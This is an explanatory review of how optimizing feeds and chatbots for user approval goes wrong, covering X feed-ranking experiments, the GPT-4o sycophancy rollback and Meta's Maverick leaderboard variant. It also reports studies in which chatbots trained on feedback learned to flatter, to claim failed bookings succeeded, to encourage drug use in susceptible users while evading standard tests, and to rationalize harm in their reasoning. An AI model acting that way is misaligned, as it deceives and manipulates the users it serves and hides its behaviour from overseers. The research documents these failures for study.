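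Comparing each person's two timelines separates the algorithm's effect from the person's choice of whom to follow. The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, and the political ones were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents, both by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about the other side. These results held for both left-leaning and right-leaning users, so the algorithm was not simply favouring one party.

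When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, people rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall than the recent tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated its political tweets lower than the recent political ones (by 0.18). The ranking apparently favored tweets that caught people's attention, even when they would have preferred to see others.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each user from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It had fewer attacks on the user's own side but about as many on opponents. Ranking a feed by considered approval instead of clicks could therefore make it more flattering without making it fairer. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility toward political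 opponents, hostile content fell sharply and people did not see more tweets from their own side.

Each person had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them from the engagement ranking, whereas a platform could search a much larger pool for polite posts from the other side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The audit captured one moment, so it could not show how writers adapt to the ranking over time.

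### Field experiments on feed ranking

Later experiments changed people's feeds for longer. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, altered how often 1,256 X users saw posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After a week, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.11 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.48 points colder. No change in engagement was statistically significant, but the study could have missed some. For example, people reshared 0.46% of posts in the feeds with less hostility and 0.74% in the comparison group.

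A larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), did find changes in use. It tested five alternative rankings with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Together, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points out of 100. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. The rise suggests that X's own ranking did not maximize the time these users spent there.

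One of the five rankings, Diverse Approval, replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted the average Republican and the average Democrat would both value. Community Notes, X's system of user-written fact checks, also selects for agreement across groups. Diverse Approval did not significantly reduce polarization by itself, and it reduced the time users spent on X. Because the ranking used predicted approval, the result is weak evidence about posts that both groups have actually approved.

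Across all five rankings, people reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The largest declines came from adding news and from showing posts that challenge political stereotypes. The ranking that added news was also one of the two that significantly reduced polarization, so a developer who judged it by users' approval might have rejected it.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment closest to a test of political tilt. It randomly assigned 4,965 US users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, perhaps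 because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it. Neither switch significantly changed polarization or party loyalty.

Gauthier and colleagues also found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news outlets. Conservative posts may have attracted more engagement, in which case the algorithm was favouring the tastes of its most responsive users. Elon Musk's purchase of the company could also explain the result, but an earlier study they cite found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before he owned the company. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because it changed which feed people saw but not whose clicks had trained the algorithm.

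## Two released chatbots tuned to mass approval: GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The same month, Meta advertised a high leaderboard score for Llama 4 Maverick that belonged to a different version from the one people could download. Both cases show a company tuning a chatbot to win the approval of many people, but it is harder to find out which of those people benefited.

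### How the GPT-4o update reached users

The April update added users' thumbs ratings to reward signals for qualities such as correctness and safety. According to OpenAI, it also included changes meant to make better use of newer data and memory of past conversations.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The combined model also did well on most offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts to check maths, coding, conversation and personality. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), and it gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns.

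The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophantic and annoying". Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

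According to a New York Times investigation, summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a version labelled HH won the A/B tests because its users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH, found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management went ahead. OpenAI, by contrast, says that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. In both accounts, users' behaviour in the A/B tests counted for more than the staff's judgement.

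### How a new signal can tip the balance

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As a simplified example, suppose the total reward is a weighted average of the primary signal and a prediction of thumbs ratings. An agreeable answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on thumbs. If thumbs get 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.4 points higher overall, but if they get 40%, the agreeable answer scores 0.2 points higher.

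The winner changes when the weight on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings passes one third. Several changes that look harmless alone could together push the weight past that point. If the KL penalty was weak, reinforcement learning would then turn the new winner's small lead into a large change in behaviour. OpenAI did not give the actual weights in either statement, so this only illustrates its explanation.

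OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Return visits are a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, which records a reaction to a single answer, but they reportedly favoured HH too. People may come back to a chatbot because it flatters them, so a developer who replaces thumbs-up ratings with return visits could end up with the same problem.

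We can't tell from the GPT-4o episode how much the thumbs signal contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Training the same model with and without thumbs ratings would be a cleaner test, as researchers have done with simulated users.

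### Who liked the flattering version

The simplest reading is that GPT-4o learned to flatter and agree with every user, but a small, responsive group could also raise average approval or return visits. Suppose 60% of ChatGPT's users normally return the next day. A new version raises this to 70% among the fifth of users who most enjoy praise and lowers it to 59% among everyone else. The average rises to 61.2%, so the new version wins the A/B test despite putting off some of the other users. The average would rise by the same amount if everyone became slightly more likely to return. Thumbs ratings could mislead in a similar way if people who like agreement click more often than people who prefer frankness.

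Users clearly wanted different things. People in the A/B test had liked the update, but its release brought many complaints. Flattery may please people at first and irritate them after a few days, or the people who complained may differ from those who kept coming back. When OpenAI later moved to GPT-5, other users missed GPT-4o's friendliness. The Decoder reports that OpenAI restored a warmer tone and customizable personalities in October 2025. Neither set of complaints shows how many users held each view.

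Some users may have approved of answers that harmed them. The New York Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. The April update cannot be the whole cause, because Altman had begun receiving worrying emails by March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody had before, and the version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Separate ratings for vulnerable users would not necessarily have revealed the danger, because those users might have given high ratings, so OpenAI would have needed to look at what happened to them.

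Neither OpenAI's two statements nor The Decoder's summary of the investigation includes ratings by user group, so they don't show whether GPT-4o flattered everyone or favored the users who most enjoy flattery. It could also have targeted its flattery, since a model with access to memory could learn who wants praise.

OpenAI acknowledged that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference." It promised a choice of default personalities and said it was exploring ways to gather "democratic feedback" on how ChatGPT should behave. A choice of personalities can satisfy both people who want warmth and people who want bluntness, but it doesn't remove the incentive to flatter, because OpenAI could still tune each personality to the approval of the people who choose it.

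OpenAI also said it would test new versions for sycophancy before launch and block a release over issues such as deception or personality, even if the A/B tests looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some versions early, although volunteers are another self-selected group of raters. The company still faced commercial pressure. In October 2025, according to The Decoder, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

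### The version of Maverick that voters saw

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave a score of 1417 on Arena, then called LMArena, for an "experimental chat version". That score put Meta in second place. The downloadable model was a different version, and testers soon noticed. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the leaderboard version was labeled as optimized for conversation.

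Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. In an extreme example from Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings to AI developers, the model was asked what time it was and replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but no simple answer.

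Arena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on April 12. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* notes that it finished behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 30-place drop may exaggerate the difference, because neighbouring models often had nearly equal scores. The released version also wasn't weak by every standard. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch tracked at the time.

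Arena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Arena added that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model to optimize for human preference. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one, optimized for chat, also did well on the leaderboard, according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets. He blamed the uneven quality people were reporting on services that had not finished setting up the new models.

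Meta did not explain in these statements how it had customized the experimental version. The comparison therefore shows that Arena's voters strongly preferred one version, but not which differences they were responding to.

### Adjusting votes for length and formatting

Arena already had a way to estimate how much a model's presentation helps it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that started the leaderboard, asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The method, called style control, adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

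P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + c × z)

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores, z measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and c measures how much voters favour length. In practice the formula also includes terms for formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. The scores and style effects are estimated together from all the votes, and the adjusted ranking uses only the scores.

Suppose model A writes longer answers than model B and wins 60% of their comparisons. The unadjusted gap between their scores is 0.41, or about 70 points on Arena's scale. If A's extra length accounts for 0.30 of that gap, its adjusted lead is less than 20 points. The formula predicts that A would win about 53% of the time if both models wrote answers of the same length.

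The ranking changed when LMSYS applied this method to real votes. Length had by far the largest effect, and Arena calls the effects of formatting secondary. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and to how positive or negative an answer sounds, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

Style control lowered the experimental Maverick from second place to fifth. If length and formatting were its main advantages over the released version, one might expect it to fall much further. Voters may also have liked its tone, or its answers may have been better in substance. Style control could also have underestimated the effect of such an unusual style, because it estimates a single effect of length from comparisons between many models.

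The adjustment can also remove real differences in quality. Voters do not compare a long and a short version of the same answer, so the method has to estimate the effect of length from answers that may differ in other ways too. If longer answers are often more complete, the adjustment subtracts some of the credit for completeness. Arena acknowledges the same problem with sentiment, since cheerful answers might also tend to be better.

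Style control also pools everyone's votes, so it does not solve the problem of groups that disagree. If half the voters like long answers and the other half dislike them just as strongly, the estimated effect of length is close to zero, and the adjustment changes almost nothing even though many individual votes depend on length. A rival leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, also adjusts for loading time, but adding another correction of this kind would still capture only the voters' average taste.

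### Choosing among private variants

Meta made heavy use of Arena's private testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. The researchers identified each anonymous model's maker by asking the model, so some attributions may be wrong. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals.

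A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score can gain from luck as well as from a more popular model. To measure this luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Their simulation suggested that testing many variants could raise the best score a lot, but the paper gives inconsistent figures. In one place it reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and in another about 50 points from 20.

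Arena replied that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error of roughly 20 points either way for each. It also objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated that luck would add about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, enough to win just under 52% of comparisons with an equally good model. That gain would shrink as new votes arrived.

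Arena has the better argument about luck, because new votes correct a lucky score, but a company still gains from choosing a more popular variant. In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena separates the two effects and describes helping companies find their best model as part of a benchmark's job.

Choosing the most popular variant optimizes for pooled approval, even without training on the votes. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best variant can be expected to score about 40 points above the mean, so it should win about 56% of comparisons with a typical variant. Everyone benefits from this choice if the variants differ mainly in accuracy, but if they differ mainly in chattiness, it favours the voters who like chatty answers.

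The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was fair to smaller developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found no private models from academic laboratories and argued that only some companies knew about the option. Arena pointed out that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the platform had room for. Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself in early 2025.

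### Training on the leaderboard's data

Companies can also train on the prompts that voters submit. To estimate how much this helps, the Cohere researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different amounts of Arena data. They tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena users. For ArenaHard, GPT-4o judged the copies' answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B.

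| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score barely changed. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the experiment does not show that a model would rise on the real leaderboard. The researchers had relied on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena rankings, but that correlation comes from comparing existing models and may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The MMLU scores also don't show whether the model improved at other kinds of conversation, since a multiple-choice exam tests very little of what makes a chatbot useful.

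Training on Arena data probably helps partly because voters' prompts recur. Between November 2024 and April 2025, about 20% of the single-question conversations in the researchers' sample were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A company that runs its own model can record every prompt Arena sends to it. Under LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a company testing an unreleased model could also receive up to 20% of the votes.

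The researchers estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Arena accused the researchers of undercounting open models, which they put at 8.8% of the total and Arena put at 40.9%. Most of that dispute is about definitions. The paper counts fully open-source models separately from those whose developers publish only the weights, and its figures for the two add up to 38.6%.

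### Whose approval the leaderboard measures

*The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests that Arena's users are disproportionately software developers, which may explain the many puzzles and maths problems. One released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A company that tunes a chatbot to Arena could therefore favour developers over the wider public. The experimental Maverick's emojis and long answers to simple questions do not fit this explanation especially well, because it is not obvious that developers want them.

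Surge AI offers some evidence that other raters would judge differently. Its reviewers disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes they checked, about the rate expected by chance. Surge has a commercial interest in showing that volunteers rate badly, and the figure doesn't show whether the voters disagreed among themselves.

*Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* recounts that users were puzzled by Maverick's high rank on Arena because they found the model unimpressive. But they had used the released version, while Arena's voters had rated an experimental one. Those users might have liked the experimental version as much as the voters did, so their complaints are less informative than they seem.

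Meta reported in its announcement that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and gave answers with a strong political lean half as often. These figures do not show whether conservatives and liberals liked the answers equally, or whether the experimental chat version behaved the same way.

Neither Meta's announcement, *The Leaderboard Illusion* nor Arena's reply breaks down approval of Maverick by voter group. Researchers can sort Arena's published comparisons by topic or language, but a prompt gives only a rough idea of who wrote it. As with GPT-4o, the published results don't show whether the experimental version pleased nearly everyone with its friendliness or pleased a majority while annoying people who wanted short answers.

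Arena has since closed the loophole that Meta used. Its policy, updated on April 30, 2026, requires a company to confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ, or if the public cannot use the model within two weeks of its score appearing. The score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

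According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test several variants in private and see the results once each has at least 1,000 votes. Meta could still pick the variant that voters liked best, but it would have to release that variant to everyone. The release requirement makes the leaderboard a more accurate guide to what people will get, but it also means that a style chosen to please Arena's voters now reaches users who never voted.

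## Training on thumbs-up from simulated users, a few of them easily swayed

The public evidence on GPT-4o and Maverick includes no ratings by user group, so it cannot show whether either chatbot learned to treat some users differently. Researchers who simulate users can decide in advance which responses each user will reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% of users who rewarded it, while still giving everyone else acceptable advice.

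### Four settings in which bad answers earn good ratings

The researchers designed four kinds of conversation in which an answer can please users and still be bad for them.

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Struggles with a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft, and wants permission to carry on | Encouragement | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
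| Booking-assistance | Wants to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always fails | No mention of an error | Claim that the booking succeeded, ignore the failure, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
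| Political-questions | Asks a question that hints at the user's politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations. In one, a pharmacist who spends too much on scratch cards is thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for more cards. After training, the chatbot called the plan clever and suggested how to keep colleagues from noticing.

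The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In three of the settings, the same model also rated each answer from 1 to 10. Its prompt for rating described what the user wanted, for example that the chatbot should "affirm their decision to overspend".

Real users seldom click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so out of every 160 conversations the researchers counted only the 10 with the highest scores as thumbs-up and the 10 with the lowest as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which makes answers marked good more likely and answers marked bad less likely, without needing two answers to the same prompt. The updated chatbot held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the scores stopped rising.

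In the first experiments, every user rewarded bad answers. Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved acceptably outside some action-advice conversations, though it already tended to agree with users' politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

### Encouragement for 2% of users

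Williams and colleagues divided the therapy-talk users into two groups, since it is unrealistic to assume that everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to drink or steal. Susceptible users rewarded such encouragement, and the others rewarded being told to stop. The chatbot also saw notes about each user, as a commercial chatbot with memory might. The notes on susceptible users included a trait such as relying too heavily on the chatbot's advice, while the notes on the others described them as independent.

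The researchers then varied the share of susceptible users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising the rest appropriately. The rate of harm among susceptible users hardly depended on their share.

A model trained with 10% susceptible users could change its advice based on a line or two of notes about the user. In two prompts that were identical except for those notes, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small dose would get him through the week. The model told him to take the drug when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but suggested exercise or meditation when they described him as willing to examine how his addiction affects his family.

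### Why a small group can get its way

The notes let the chatbot treat each group differently, so training does not tilt it toward the majority. For example, if susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and caution 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 3 and caution 8, the chatbot earns the highest ratings by encouraging susceptible users and cautioning everyone else.

| Behaviour | Susceptible users (2%) | Everyone else (98%) | Average rating |
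|---|---|---|---|
| Caution for all | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for all | 9 | 3 | 3.12 |
| Encouragement only for susceptible users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Targeting gets the highest average rating whatever the groups' sizes, and it doesn't lower anyone else's rating. Similarly, a candidate who mentions a wasteful harbour only in the harbour town loses few votes elsewhere. But the average rises by only 0.1, so a developer who watched only the average would see little sign of the change.

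The exact solution for RLHF with a KL penalty gives the same result, because it applies to each prompt separately. If the notes are part of the prompt, the best answer for a susceptible user doesn't depend on how many such users there are.

In practice, a model learns from a limited number of examples, so rarity still matters to some extent. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of examples from susceptible users probably matters more than their share. They point out that a language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. In the earlier experiments with simulated groups, a 1% minority was hard to serve partly because it supplied so few comparisons. By contrast, a 2% minority of a chatbot's 500 million users would be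 10 million people.

Paid raters are harder to target than users because, as Williams and colleagues note, a chatbot usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. With users, it can find clues in their messages and stored memories.

### When the cue is arbitrary or has to be inferred

Describing users as gullible comes close to telling the chatbot whom to exploit, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, this time with equal numbers of susceptible users and others. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described them as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" made the safety-trained model more careful.

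They also removed the notes. When users' messages made their attitude fairly clear, the chatbot again learned quickly. When the messages were ambiguous, it struggled to tell users apart in a single exchange but had no trouble over two exchanges.

In the hardest version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. Targeting users on such weak evidence therefore harmed many who had not wanted encouragement.

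The researchers expect these rates to change with the share of susceptible users, and a calculation suggests how. With the ratings in the table above, encouragement gets a higher average rating than caution only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. Suppose the chatbot detects some sign in 75% of susceptible users and 20% of others. If the two groups are equal in size, 79% of the people who show the sign are susceptible, so encouraging them gets the higher average rating. If only 2% of users are susceptible, just 7% of the people who show the sign are, and caution does better. Encouraging people who show the sign gets the higher average rating once susceptible users make up more than about 21% of the total.

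The finding about 2% therefore depends on a clear cue. When the cue is unclear, group size matters again, because the chatbot has to treat users it can't tell apart in the same way.

### Why average tests missed it

Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. One sycophancy test measures whether a chatbot's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. Another measures whether its feedback on an argument, a poem or a maths solution becomes kinder when the user claims to like the work. In the toxicity test, the chatbot completes unfinished sentences.

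Even chatbots trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as before training. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users was indistinguishable from the original model. The test prompts contained no notes about a dependent user, so they never triggered the behaviour. An average score could still hide the problem even if the test included such notes as often as they occurred in training. If every answer to the susceptible 2% were harmful and no other answer were, the overall rate of harm would be 2%.

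A reader of the blog post asked whether the tests would reveal the harm if they included the susceptible users' notes. One of the researchers guessed that the results would look much worse, but had not tested this.

Language models that read whole conversations recognized most of the harm in therapy-talk and political-questions. They were less reliable at spotting subtle steering in the other two settings. An outside tester would also struggle to use this method, because it needs conversations like those in the training data, which only the developer has.

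The chatbot's written reasoning was not a reliable warning of harmful advice either. When the researchers told it to explain its motives before answering, it almost always justified such advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain, according to the notes, that the user would die from taking methamphetamine. The chatbot usually recommended the drug anyway, and in one answer it reasoned that the doctors were wrong.

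### Attempts to prevent it

The first remedy mixed ordinary safety training into every round, using public datasets of human judgements about harmful answers. This did little to reduce harm in therapy-talk, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on them might have concluded that the problem was solved.

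The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions of the filter, including one with a long list of principles, one that scored harm from 1 to 5, and one that used rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

The filter failed for two reasons. In therapy-talk and political-questions, it caught most harmful conversations, but among the conversations that remained, slightly more encouraging answers still earned higher ratings, and the chatbot extrapolated from them to far worse behaviour. By the end, the filter was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often failed to recognize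 as harmful.

Filtering the finished chatbot's answers instead would have blocked most of the harm in therapy-talk and political-questions without removing what the chatbot had learned.

### How far the result carries

The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful answers and the chatbot can recognize those users, but not how many such users exist. The simulated raters followed instructions about what to like, and the researchers deliberately built in some of the loopholes. They even told the booking chatbot in its instructions that users would not know about an error unless it told them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic, but argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users behaves this way.

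Real ratings can also conflict with safety. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting heart reactions sometimes penalized justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them. Nie and colleagues found that the balance of positive and negative ratings differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict ratings from the type of conversation instead of the quality of the answer. Nie and colleagues decided not to train their chatbot directly on such signals. Neither team tested whether models targeted particular users.

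In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens repeated three of the settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users in each setting were susceptible. They used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, whereas the original method picked the best- and worst-rated conversations across many prompts. For each model, they measured how much more harmfully it treated susceptible users than others. The table shows how this difference was related to model size, on a scale from −1 (larger models always targeted less) to 1 (larger models always targeted more).

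| Setting | How the chatbot could recognize susceptible users | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Notes describing their character | −0.84 |
| Action-advice | A style of writing that seeks validation | 0.81 |
| Political-questions | A style of writing that suggests fixed views | 0.72 |

Larger models were apparently better at detecting a warning that someone was vulnerable and at exploiting hints in how people wrote. When Eshuijs and colleagues told the action-advice chatbot that it was a therapist, the link between model size and targeting disappeared. The results came close to the therapy-talk pattern only when the researchers also described users' vulnerability in notes and removed the differences in writing style.

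Safety training seems to explain why larger models did better in therapy-talk. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it targeted susceptible users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. Models could also raise their ratings without targeting. Some gave susceptible users fairly safe answers and still earned high ratings from them, and asking the user questions raised ratings in both advice settings. All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size pattern may not hold for the much larger models that companies now release.

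*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) comes closest to directly comparing targeting with a shift for everyone. It trained empathetic chatbots on the satisfaction of a mixed group of users, some of whom were at fault in the situations they described. When the chatbot could see which type of user it was talking to, it learned to target users much as in Williams and colleagues' experiment. When the type was hidden, it became more willing to take every user's side, even with users who had explicitly asked for the opposite. It could still distinguish people who were at fault from those who were not, but it required less before endorsing either.

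The theory of hidden context predicts this kind of compromise. Hiding users' traits can therefore prevent targeting but still leave everyone with answers that suit the people who reward validation.

### Whether chatbots adapt to who the user is

More recent models can use personal details against people without special training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, had 15 models act as a company's assistant. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without further instructions, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When it had hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited the customer's tight finances as the reason.

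Twelve of the 15 models exploited customers' distress or financial strain. The nine open models exploited customers who mentioned financial strain 10.4 percentage points more often than those who said money was no problem. Distress raised the rate by 6.7 points. But the models exploited customers who admitted to knowing little about the subject slightly less often than those who claimed to know it well. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the company's preferred option. The models' goal came from a prompt, so the study shows that they can target vulnerable people, but not that training on approval leads them to do so.

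Political answers can also change with the user's identity. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on 450 policy questions. The prompts included a description of the user's political group, the user's opinion, both or neither. A panel of three models, including two of the 13, scored each answer from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

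All 13 models moved toward the views they associated with the user's group, even when the user expressed no opinion. How far they moved varied widely. Kimi K2.5 moved up to 9 points right for conservative groups and 7 points left for progressive ones, while Mistral Small 3.2 had a total range of 4 points.

Models that responded more strongly to users' identity tended to respond more weakly to their stated opinions (a correlation of −0.76). Kimi K2.5 even moved away from the opinions users stated, so a sycophancy test that only has users state their views would rate it as fairly resistant and miss how much it adapts to identity.

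The shift was also harder to notice when the model knew the user's group than when it knew the user's opinion. Judges found that 18% of answers treated one position as the only defensible one when the model knew nothing about the user, compared with 30% when it knew the user's group and 38% when it knew the user's opinion.

The test probably exaggerates what happens in ordinary use. Its prompt contained a detailed political profile of the user, a request for an opinion on a news story for that user, and an instruction not to mention the profile. A model could reasonably treat this as a request for a tailored answer. The Princeton audit, which used people's own ChatGPT accounts and memories, found only a small shift toward the user's party.

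Fu and colleagues did not compare models before and after training on ratings, so the shifts may come from associations in the text the models first learned from. Their questions were also about policy choices with no single correct answer, so the results don't show whether chatbots change factual answers to suit a user's group.

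## Language models trained to win simulated votes, sales and engagement

A chatbot that recognizes its users can please a small group without annoying anyone else, but a campaign speech or advertisement usually reaches everyone in the same form, so a phrase may appeal to one voter and put off another. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to write such messages for simulated audiences. The audiences came to prefer the trained models' messages, which also contained more populist language and, in most cases, more unsupported claims.

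### Training on the majority's choice

El and Zou used two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the election task, a model read a congressional candidate's biography and wrote a one-paragraph speech. It was instructed to be as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the biography. In the other two tasks, it wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

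GPT-4o-mini played all 20 members of the audience. Each had a short biography based on a film character, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* or a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. The characters read two speeches for the same candidate, commented on them and voted for one.

The researchers then trained the model in one of two ways. Rejection fine-tuning makes the majority's choice more likely, along with the reasoning that the model wrote before it, and discards the losing speech. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what all 20 characters thought. It minimizes

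−log P(winning speech | biography) − sum over 20 voters of log P(voter's comments | biography, both speeches)

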